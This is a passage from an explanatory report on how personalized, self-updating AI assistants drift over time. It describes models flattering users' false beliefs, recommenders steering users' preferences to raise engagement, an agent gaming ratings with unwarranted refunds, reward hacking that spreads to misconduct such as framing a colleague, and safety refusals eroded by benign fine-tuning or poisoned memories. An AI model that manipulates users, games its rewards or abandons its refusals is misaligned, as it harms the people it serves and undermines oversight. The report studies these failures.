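| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% | 55.7% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% | 62.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% | 78.6% |

With Mem0, the model did little better on the moral questions than the 50% it would get by guessing. The effect on science and medicine was small, which suggests that opinions sway a model less when it can check them against facts.

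Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the way memory systems shorten conversations. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had openly accepted the correction. Saving the assistant's replies along with the user's, or summarizing the whole exchange, substantially reduced the problem.

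True beliefs in memory had the opposite effect, leading models to correct their answers to 72–87% of the moral questions they had first got wrong. The models relied on the beliefs in memory whether they were true or false, so flattery alone does not explain their answers.

### What less memory costs

A vendor could reduce flattery by showing the model fewer memories, but would lose some of the benefit of personalization. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both in *PersistBench*, testing 18 models on cases where a stored belief should not affect the answer and on cases where the model needed a memory to answer well.

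The median model failed 97.8% of the sycophancy cases. The rate would be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers had searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59% of cases. If its three answers were independent and all the cases equally difficult, about 26% of its individual answers would have been bad.

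The researchers then showed models only memories whose text was similar enough to the question. At the strictest setting they report, the average rate of sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate of failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Using a second model to choose relevant memories kept more of the helpful ones but hardly reduced sycophancy. This makes sense because a user's mistaken belief about overtime is highly relevant to a question about overtime.

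The model therefore has to decide what to do with a memory after retrieving it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent appropriately ignores, limits, updates or uses what it has retrieved. Asking a model to think about this first is not enough. When Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash consider whether it needed the personal information before answering, its score on the sycophancy test improved from 14.9 to 34.0, still far below the 99.8 it got without any personal information.

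### Telling training effects from context effects

The memory studies changed only the context, not the models' weights, so the increases they found came from the context. They can't show why the models respond to a profile with flattery. Earlier training on people's preferences may have created a tendency to flatter, which the profile then brings out.

Therapy-talk involved both. In simplified form, the results were:

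| Model | Notes describe an independent user | Notes describe a gullible user |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on user feedback | Appropriate advice | Appropriate advice |
| After training on user feedback | Appropriate advice | Encourages harm |

Training created the harmful behaviour, and the notes determined which users received it. If an engineer tested the trained model with memory switched off, the harm would probably disappear, and the engineer might conclude the notes had caused it. Flattery caused by context alone would also disappear in this test. To tell the two causes apart, the engineer has to give the same notes to the model from before the training. If that model gives sound advice, the fault is in the new weights, and another user with similar notes could trigger it again even after the first user's notes are gone.

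## How an adapting system changes the customers it learns from

Comparing a model before and after training shows what the training did only if the customers stayed the same in the meantime, and they often don't. Suppose the furniture shop's staff kept 90% of the assistant's offers of store credit in spring but keep only 60% in autumn. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The customer changed for outside reasons. The owner has told staff to give less credit.
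- The system changed the customer. Staff have seen so many offers of credit that they have become stricter.
- The updates changed the model. Its offers have become long and muddled, and staff would have deleted them in spring too.

People call all of these drift, and they can produce the same numbers in the log. But if the shop has a new rule, the assistant should follow it, and if the updates have made the drafts worse, the vendor should repair the model. If the assistant changed the shop, someone has to decide whether the change was good.

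To find out whether the model's updates caused the change, the vendor can have an old version write a random share of the drafts. If staff now delete the offers in those drafts as often as in the current version's, the updates aren't the cause. Separating outside causes from the assistant's own influence is harder, because it requires a comparison with similar shops that never used the assistant.

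### Changes with outside causes

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ordinary events change what people want. It surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again in the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 events studied, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points.

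Some of these shifts probably came from careless rating or would have happened without the event. But even if half of them did, a person who tried something new every two weeks would still have about two real shifts a year.

Li and colleagues then tested whether models detect such changes, using six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but she mentions only the new job. Each test question offered five replies, and if a preference had changed, one of the replies fitted the old preference. All 25 models picked this outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly among the wrong replies. The best model answered 52.8% of all questions correctly.

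Forgetting doesn't explain the errors, because two of the newest models did no better when they were given only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. The test is harsh on the models, though, because many chief executives enjoy Socratic discussion, and some users never expressed their new preference before the question.

Feedback makes the problem easier, because the customer's reactions show the new preference. SDPO, for example, adapted quickly when a simulated user's preference flipped. But a system that averages over its whole log adapts slowly. If the shop's staff kept 90% of 200 credit offers under the old rule and 10% of the next 50, the overall keep rate is still 74%. The vendor can give older cases less weight, but the estimate then depends on fewer cases and becomes noisier.

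### When a model changes its own training data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A personalized assistant can have a similar effect. The customer gets used to the current version, and the next version learns from her logged reactions.

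Suppose an assistant has a setting for how much detail it gives, where 0 is the base model's level. A bookkeeper would prefer a setting of 1 if she had never used the assistant. But she gets used to what she reads, so her average preference is

1 + 0.5 × the current setting.

Each retraining moves the setting to whatever she preferred under the previous version. When the setting is 0, she prefers 1, so the next version uses 1. At 1 she prefers 1.5, and at 1.5 she prefers 1.75. The setting approaches 2, where her preference equals the setting, so further retraining changes nothing.

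The assistant now serves a preference twice as strong as she would have had without it. A developer who tracks only the gap between what she wants and what she gets will see that gap shrink from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and conclude that the model is learning well.

The outcome depends on the influence factor, which is 0.5 here:

| Influence factor | Setting after each retraining, starting from 0 | Result |
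|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Settles immediately |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | Approaches 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 | Approaches 10 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Grows by 1 each time |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | Grows faster and faster |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternates forever |

If the factor is above 1, each increase in the setting raises the bookkeeper's preference by more than the increase itself, so retraining never catches up with it. In practice, the setting would rise until it reached a limit, such as the longest reply the software allows. A negative factor describes a customer who tires of whatever she is getting.

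Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining converges to a single stable point if the data react weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to how sharply the loss (the error that training minimizes) curves. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can move per unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope can change. With squared error, as in the bookkeeper's case, γ and β are equal, so the influence factor has to be below 1.

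Retraining converges in more cases when it reuses data from earlier rounds, as Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*. With a factor of −1, averaging the last two rounds replaces the endless alternation with the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.63, and so on, which approaches 0.5. With a factor of 1.5, the same averaging only slows the growth.

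A stable model isn't necessarily the best one, even by its own measure of error. An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows why, here with invented numbers. Half of a vendor's customers would accept a suggestion 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, but the model's predictions pull their behaviour along. In the first group, the acceptance rate is

0.7 + 0.2 × (prediction − 0.5),

and the second group mirrors it. Retraining settles on a prediction of 75% for the first group, which is then exactly right. Yet a prediction of 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), although the true rate is then only 77%. The exaggerated prediction makes people more predictable, and this reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

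Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable point and the best point are close together when the influence is weak and the loss is strongly curved, but they can be far apart when the influence is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error. When many customers share a model, retraining can also settle at the expense of small groups. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a variant designed to protect them.

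The theory assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it. This leaves out both outside causes of change and habits. After a year of detailed explanations, the bookkeeper might not go back to preferring 1 even if the vendor reset the assistant to 0. Researchers have started to look for ways to recognize drift that a model's own predictions have caused, as in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024).

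### Making customers easier to satisfy

The model changes the bookkeeper's preference by accident, because retraining only fits the model to the data. Training can also favour such changes when they improve the model's score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks, which can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

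Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. It can happen because individual users' interests change or because some kinds of user leave. The shift isn't always bad. A collision-warning system for drivers, for example, changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site where showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers came back more often if the top article interested them. They trained 20 recommenders in parallel to predict clicks. In one version, they regularly replaced the least accurate fifth of the recommenders with copies of the most accurate fifth. This selection improved accuracy, but readers' interests also changed more, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained.

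Each recommender learned only from the current click, but the selection rewarded longer-term influence, because a recommender that had already made its readers predictable scored higher. A vendor could unintentionally reward the same kind of influence by testing several versions of an assistant for a month each and keeping the one with the best results. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the recommenders between groups of readers so that none would benefit from its own influence. This worked in simpler tests but not on the news site.

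Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender trained to look ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users with different politics. Each recommendation came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender was rewarded for clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on research into polarization on social media, that seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own.

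The recommender first tested left-wing users' reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and this made them more likely to click on left-wing articles later. It exploited every user except the centrist in this way.

Rough arithmetic shows why showing a strongly left-wing user some right-wing articles can increase total clicks. The user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. The simulation capped the click rate at 75%. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles to that cap, those eight would get about one click and the remaining 22 articles, all left-wing, would get 16 or 17, for a total of about 17.

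Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation it wouldn't have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's opinions. This definition separates steering from ordinary influence, although we can make the comparison exactly only in a simulation.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much such steering costs users. Their simulated users gradually came to like what they expected to be shown, and users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy. One recommender maximized engagement at the next step and another over the whole interaction. The researchers then scored the items that users had chosen according to three sets of preferences:

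| Engagement judged by | Next step only | Long term | Long term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's preferences at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best when its choices were judged by users' preferences at the time, but those choices were worthless by the preferences users started with. The penalized version also had to do well by two other sets of preferences, including the initial ones. This lowered engagement by about 30% but kept users' preferences much closer to their initial ones. The next-step recommender also changed users' preferences, though less than the long-term one did.

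These simulations show that ordinary training can find and use a way to change people when one exists, but not how easily real people change, because the researchers built the influence into the simulations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where the long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and that real preferences are more complicated.

The results also complicate one remedy for flattery. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But if training counts rewards over a longer period, or horizon, the model has more time to gain reward by changing the user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under weak conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence people. Shortening the horizon can remove that incentive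 but create others.

### Which preferences should the system serve?

A 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger, and it is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow. If the assistant can also influence what she wants, it could soothe her worries about her health until she is content to eat burgers every day. She would then approve of what it had done, though her earlier self would be horrified.

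The paper formalizes the difficulty by making the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state can change, including through the system's own actions. If the best policy differs depending on which state's reward function is used, a designer has to choose which state to judge by.

One answer is to serve the person's preferences at each moment, adding up R_θₜ, the reward according to her state at time t. This respects her right to change her mind, but it also rewards the system for making her easy to please. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him the first one loses the system 100 points. But it also turns him into a believer, so every later one earns 100 points. Over more than two steps, the system earns the most by converting him.

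Another answer is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences, R_θ₀. The system then gains nothing by making Bob a believer if he began as a sceptic, but if he began as a believer, the best policy is to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a client wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, then keeps encouraging that thinking when he might otherwise have begun to question it.

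An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences still has an incentive to influence that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. An assistant that serves this ambition would motivate him to become one, and he would then dislike life as a poet.

A designer could instead serve the preferences the person ends up with, because she can then look back on the whole experience. But the system may have produced her approval, as with Alice and the burgers.

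In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues also used "natural" preferences, the ones a person would develop without the system. This allows people to change without rewarding the system for changing them. But nobody can observe these preferences in someone who has used the system, and random recommendations are only a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Natural changes also aren't always good, and most people would welcome some kinds of influence, such as a tutor getting a pupil interested in algebra.

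The most cautious answer is to allow only influence that is clearly desirable from every point of view. Few changes would pass this test. For example, somebody who takes up running may have hated the idea beforehand. The 2024 paper compares eight ways to define the system's goal. Each one either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best policy.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that mathematics alone can't settle the matter. Bob's case would have the same mathematical structure if the assistant had persuaded him to take up running, yet many people would judge it differently. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to weigh a person's past self against their future self.

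The problem is easier for a firm than for an individual. If the payroll company changes its refund policy, the person in charge can approve the change, and the vendor can ask for that approval before the assistant adapts. An individual has no separate authority to approve her changes. She can write down rules for her assistant, as Alice did, but the same problem arises when she asks it to break them.

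### Google DeepMind's five-day study

Real people provide some evidence about how personalized assistants affect their users. For *Tailored to you*, published in September 2026, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The daily topics included setting boundaries and showing appreciation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups:

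- In the memory group, the chatbot received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations.
- In the survey group, it received a description of the participant based on a long questionnaire about their personality, life and hobbies.
- In the control group, it had no personal information.

Participants in the first two groups noticed the difference and rated the chatbot as much more personalized. They also answered questions after every session. The main daily results were:

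| Measure | Average change per session, control group | Effect of personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | None found |
| Chatbot's competence | +0.14 | None found |
| Chatbot's usefulness | +0.14 | None found |
| Depth of conversation, as participants rated it | +0.11 | None found |
| Personal details in participants' messages | +0.16 | Memory: a further +0.10 per session |
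| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | Lower after day one (memory −0.34, survey −0.39), then survey rose by a further 0.05 per session |

People felt closer to the chatbot and thought better of it as the week went on, whether or not it had any information about them. By the end, they also found it more acceptable in general to share intimate information with chatbots and to seek friendship, care or advice from them. Personalization didn't strengthen these changes. Both personalized groups ended up slightly less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than the control group, and the memory group was also less accepting of seeking care from them.

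Akbulut and colleagues attribute the shared changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the topic changed every day. The evidence on personalization is stronger because the researchers assigned personalization at random.

People in the memory group increasingly revealed more about themselves than the control group did, but didn't rate their conversations as deeper. After the last session, they also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in a task about unusual uses for a household object. The groups didn't differ in how many impossible suggestions they accepted, so this isn't clear evidence of over-reliance.

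Both personalized groups were initially less willing to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may put people off if it seems to know too much too soon. This can't fully explain the memory group's reaction, because its chatbot had no memories on the first day. But that chatbot had the same instructions to personalize its replies as the survey group's chatbot, and these may have changed how it gave advice.

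The most important effect may be on users' relationships with other people. After the five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable than before asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People in the survey group remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.

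Of the outcomes registered in advance, only the survey group's result for experts differed significantly from the control group's after correction for multiple tests. The difference for friends narrowly missed significance. The findings on personal details, plausible suggestions and willingness to take advice came from exploratory tests without this correction, although the finding on advice was strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Personalization had no significant effect on regret, how creepy people found the chatbot, or their confidence in their own abilities. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

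The study covered only five days and had no later follow-up, so it can't show whether these changes last. Closeness may level off once the novelty fades, or it may keep growing for months. The drop in comfort with human advisers may disappear within a week, or people may gradually stop asking their friends for advice. The study also can't show how much people would come to depend on a chatbot they used by choice, because participants were paid to discuss topics the researchers had chosen.

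The study also did not test the feedback loop itself. The personalized chatbots received different text, but nobody retrained them on participants' reactions, so their weights could not move towards whatever made people easier to please. Even with weekly retraining, which Shopify uses for its workflow assistant, the study would have ended before the first update.

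## What repeated updates do to the model's other abilities and its safety training

An update that teaches the assistant the furniture shop's refund policy can also change how it handles requests that never appear in the shop's log. The assistant may get worse at arithmetic, or stop refusing requests it should refuse. When later training makes a model lose earlier abilities, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer, researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in modern language models.

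### Why a network forgets

A toy model with two weights shows the mechanism. The assistant's tendency to refuse late refunds has strength w₁ + w₂, and its tendency to refuse to give out another shopper's address has strength w₁. At the start, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so both strengths are 1.

The shop wants the assistant to stop refusing late refunds, so the training target is w₁ + w₂ = 0. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, which is the same for both weights here, so both fall by 0.5. The assistant no longer refuses late refunds, but its tendency to protect addresses has halved.

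Setting w₁ to 1 and w₂ to −1 would have met the shop's needs equally well and kept the addresses safe. But no example in the shop's log concerns an address, so training on the log doesn't favour that solution. Once the refund error is zero, training also stops changing the weights, so w₁ doesn't move back. A real network has billions of weights, many of which contribute to several behaviours.

Adding some address requests to the training data would bring w₁ back to 1. Transformer lists this mixing of old and new data among AI companies' workarounds. But the mixing protects only the abilities that the vendor thought to include, and nobody can list everything a language model does.

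### Which training methods forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using the same prompts for both methods. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, with no KL penalty. They then tested the model on six general benchmarks covering areas such as common sense, knowledge, coding and following instructions.

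How much a model forgets depends on the training settings, so one study trained dozens of models and compared the best results from each method. With reinforcement learning, scores on earlier tasks hardly changed as the model got better at the new one. Models that improved through supervised fine-tuning lost substantial ability elsewhere, most steeply in mathematics.

Their explanation is that a task usually has many solutions, some of them much closer to the original model than others. Suppose the base model refuses half of all late refunds, and the shop's staff accept an offer of credit in either a casual or a formal style:

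| Policy | Refusal | Casual offer | Formal offer | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on accepted drafts | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Imitating an employee who always writes formally | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

Both trained policies get every draft accepted. Reinforcement learning only makes the successful drafts that the model already writes more likely, so the balance between the two styles stays the same. Imitation also copies the employee's style, which the shop didn't request. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with a right-or-wrong reward, reinforcement learning converges to the successful policy closest to the starting one.

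They tested the idea on a small network that recognized clothes and handwritten digits. They retrained it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothes. Whichever retraining method they used, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in this forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. The 96% is for KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the original model and π is the retrained one. The reverse direction, used in the table above, explained 93%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

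When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the digit network on labels chosen to be as close as possible to its original answers, supervised learning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model, which on-policy data makes easier. A firm that wants behavior far from the base model's will probably lose more of the model's other abilities. The researchers can't yet explain why a larger divergence causes more forgetting, and they don't know whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

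The shop's log contains many replies that staff rewrote, and these are examples to imitate. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a safer way to use such examples. Their method works much like SDPO, but the model rescores its answer with an expert's answer in view instead of a customer's next message. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the results were (new task / average of six old benchmarks):

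| New task | Before training | Imitation | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 / 65.5 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Some individual losses were larger than the averages. Imitation training on chemistry lowered the model's score for following precise instructions from 74.3 to 35.3, while self-distillation lowered it to 66.8. A single model also learned all three tasks in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

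Self-distillation took about four times as long as imitation. It also did worse on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was less able to learn from an example in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert answers as examples and leave learning from noisy examples and user conversations to future work.

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation can also cause severe forgetting. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in sequence, using either SDPO or GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method from *RL's Razor*. In this version of SDPO, the model rescored its answers with help such as a correct solution, not a customer's message.

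SDPO learned faster at first. After the mathematics stage it solved 56.4% of competition problems, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. But after all four stages its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score had fallen from 48.9% before any training to 9.9%. In a version that continually updated the teacher, the copy of the model that does the rescoring, scores fell to almost zero after the third stage. GRPO ended above its starting level in every category.

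Wang and colleagues point out that on-policy data doesn't guarantee a small change to the model. SDPO trains on the model's own answers, but it pushes every token towards what the teacher would have written, including wording habits unrelated to success. In the refund example, the model could learn the teacher's formal style along with the offer of credit.

The losses were greatest on tasks somewhat similar to the new one, while performance on very different tasks mostly held steady or improved. If the same is true of support work, training a model on late refunds would harm its handling of warranty claims more than its translation.

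The two self-distillation studies used different tasks and gave the teacher different information, so it's hard to say why one model kept its skills and the other lost them. A model trained with SDPO learned three preferences in a row from a simulated user without forgetting, but those preferences were compatible, and a real customer's successive requests may conflict.

### Safety training after harmless fine-tuning

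None of these studies tested whether the models still refused harmful requests. A model can lose this behavior too, as in the toy example. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data are harmless and the user means no harm.

Later work confirmed that training on harmless data can make a model less safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites 2024 research in which this happened to a Llama 2 chat model trained on school mathematics problems. Other 2024 research found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken safety the most. For comparison, training on 340 deliberately harmful examples was enough to remove GPT-4's safeguards.

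Training on a customer's log may weaken the model's refusals, because nearly every example shows the assistant doing what somebody asked, which strengthens compliance in general. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes in its review of the research that harmless examples do more damage when they resemble harmful ones.

The largest recent figure comes from *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), which tested three models that accept speech. Training them on harmless recordings raised the success rate of attempts to get around their safety rules from single digits to as much as 87%. This is a worst case because the researchers had selected the recordings by proximity, and an ordinary support log would probably do less harm.

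A model can lose some of its safety training even when it learns from its own answers. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had generated their own coding tasks and trained on them. All of the models became less safe, and the decline was gradual in the two that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps. An agent that operates a computer also lost its tendency to refuse harmful instructions and avoid phishing sites after training itself.

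The researchers tried to repair one of the coding models with a short round of safety training. This raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Some of these models started as plain text predictors, which had little safety training to lose. Most were also small, so it is uncertain how much a leading model of 2026 would lose.

### Agents that learn without new weights

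A firm could freeze the weights and let its assistant save notes, tools or procedures instead. This prevents forgetting in the weights, but the agent can still become less safe. Shao and colleagues tested this, and so did Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful requests:

| Study | What the agent accumulated | Model | Before | After |
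|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao | Coding strategies | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Shao | A better coding workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| Zhao | Memories of web tasks | GPT-4o | 37% | 50% |
| Zhao | Memories of web tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% |
| Zhao | Memories of web tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% |

Zhao and colleagues had agents save memories only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests along with the three most relevant memories. The increase in the share of requests Claude carried out would be weak evidence on its own, but all seven models got worse on all three benchmarks. Longer prompts weren't the cause, because when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the requests and Claude 17%, almost the same as without memories.

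This probably happens because the memories describe how to complete tasks, not when to refuse them. Saving examples of refusals as well made the agents safer, but they completed fewer harmless tasks. A support assistant with many saved refusals might refuse ordinary requests from shoppers.

One of Shao and colleagues' simulations, which is close to the furniture shop's situation, tested a customer-service agent that saved its past actions and the ratings they earned. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each check, but it shows that a memory can change an agent's behaviour abruptly, whereas the self-trained models declined gradually.

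The researchers also wrote misleading memories in which a harmful shortcut had worked well, and gave them to seven leading models. The models chose unsafe actions in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. Telling them to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced this to 51.4%. The same advice reduced the coding agent's rate of harmful compliance from 20.6% to 13.1%. These figures measure how easily memories can mislead a model, not how often this happens in real use.

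The harmless-looking workflow in the table generated three answers and picked the best one. Its selection step preferred detailed answers, so when the request was harmful it tended to pick the most complete harmful answer. Shao and colleagues also found that agents running on eight models made or used tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This result shows poor security practice, but it can't show a decline because the test had no earlier versions of the agents to compare with.

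An agent can also lose useful skills as it gains new memories. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that new memories can push out or suppress older ones that the agent still needs. If the shop's assistant retrieves only three cases at a time, all three could be about late deliveries after a busy Christmas.

Accumulated experience can also make an agent safer. Unlike the other agents, the household agent in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) was learning about safety. It saved lessons about hazards and checked them against results. Its first lessons were too cautious; for example, it would turn off a tap before the cup was full. The share of tasks it completed safely rose from 17.8% initially to 42.2% after 60 training episodes.

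Notes and tools are also easy to restore. *MemSkill* (2026) saves a snapshot of an agent's skills after each round of changes and restores the best one if performance falls. This check wouldn't catch a loss of safety that leaves performance unchanged. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns against treating evidence of capability as evidence of safety.

### Whether gaming spreads to other misconduct

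A model that learns to game one reward might also start to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, then misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding.

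Anthropic's models and training systems aren't public, so outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) built a similar one with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They gave the models programming problems whose tests could be cheated. Some models learned about the cheats from prompts that also prohibited cheating, and others from about 70,000 invented documents.

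The wider misconduct was harder to reproduce than the cheating. In the prompted experiments, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, but even in the runs with the most serious misconduct, they misbehaved in only about 4–6% of tests on average. Among models trained only on the documents, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had the highest average, at 12.8%. More than four fifths of that came from a single test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. When the researchers combined the prompts and the documents, one of the larger models became significantly better behaved.

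They also trained models in the same way with the cheats disabled. Most of the prompted models that could cheat did worse on two of the tests than the models that couldn't, which suggests that preventing cheating also prevents some of the misconduct. But the small Olmo model became slightly worse even without cheating, so not all of its 12.8% came from learning to cheat.

Another remedy is inoculation prompting, which means stating in the training prompt that the cheat is allowed, so that the model learns to cheat without also learning to break rules. The vendor would have to know about the cheat in advance, and the customer would still have a model that games the reward. A KL penalty should limit forgetting but may have a drawback here, because with a stronger penalty the models more often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

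These results may not apply to a model that adapts to one customer. The models in these experiments cheated in plainly forbidden ways, while Composer's needless questions and Meta's needless goodbyes would be acceptable in other conversations. If misconduct spreads because a model learns that it is a system that breaks rules, subtler gaming may spread less. But the model that Williams and colleagues trained only to give risky advice also began to lie about bookings, so training on simulated users' feedback can have wider effects too.

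### Damage in an adapter and in shared weights

Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, because it leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The adapter still affects how the assistant responds, so while the shop's adapter is active, the assistant can forget skills or stop refusing harmful requests.

With an adapter, the damage stays with one customer, and the vendor can undo it completely by removing the adapter. Further training repairs the damage less reliably. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model with a damaged adapter described a picture as an unrelated skydiving scene, and a judge model gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After additional training on harmless data, the model's answer scored 55 but was judgmental and full of stereotypes.

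Deleting the adapter also deletes everything it had learned about the shop. The vendor can avoid this by keeping older versions. At 34 MB each, a year of weekly adapters is about 1.8 GB. But if the vendor restores an older version and retrains it on the same log with the same reward, the damage is likely to return. Deleting the adapter does not remove the assistant's saved notes or tools.

Damage to shared weights affects every customer. A furniture shop's clients could receive worse answers because of training on another firm's payroll cases. The vendor can restore an older version of the shared model, but then all customers lose what it has learned since. Adapters trained on the newer version may also stop working properly, because they were fitted to different weights.

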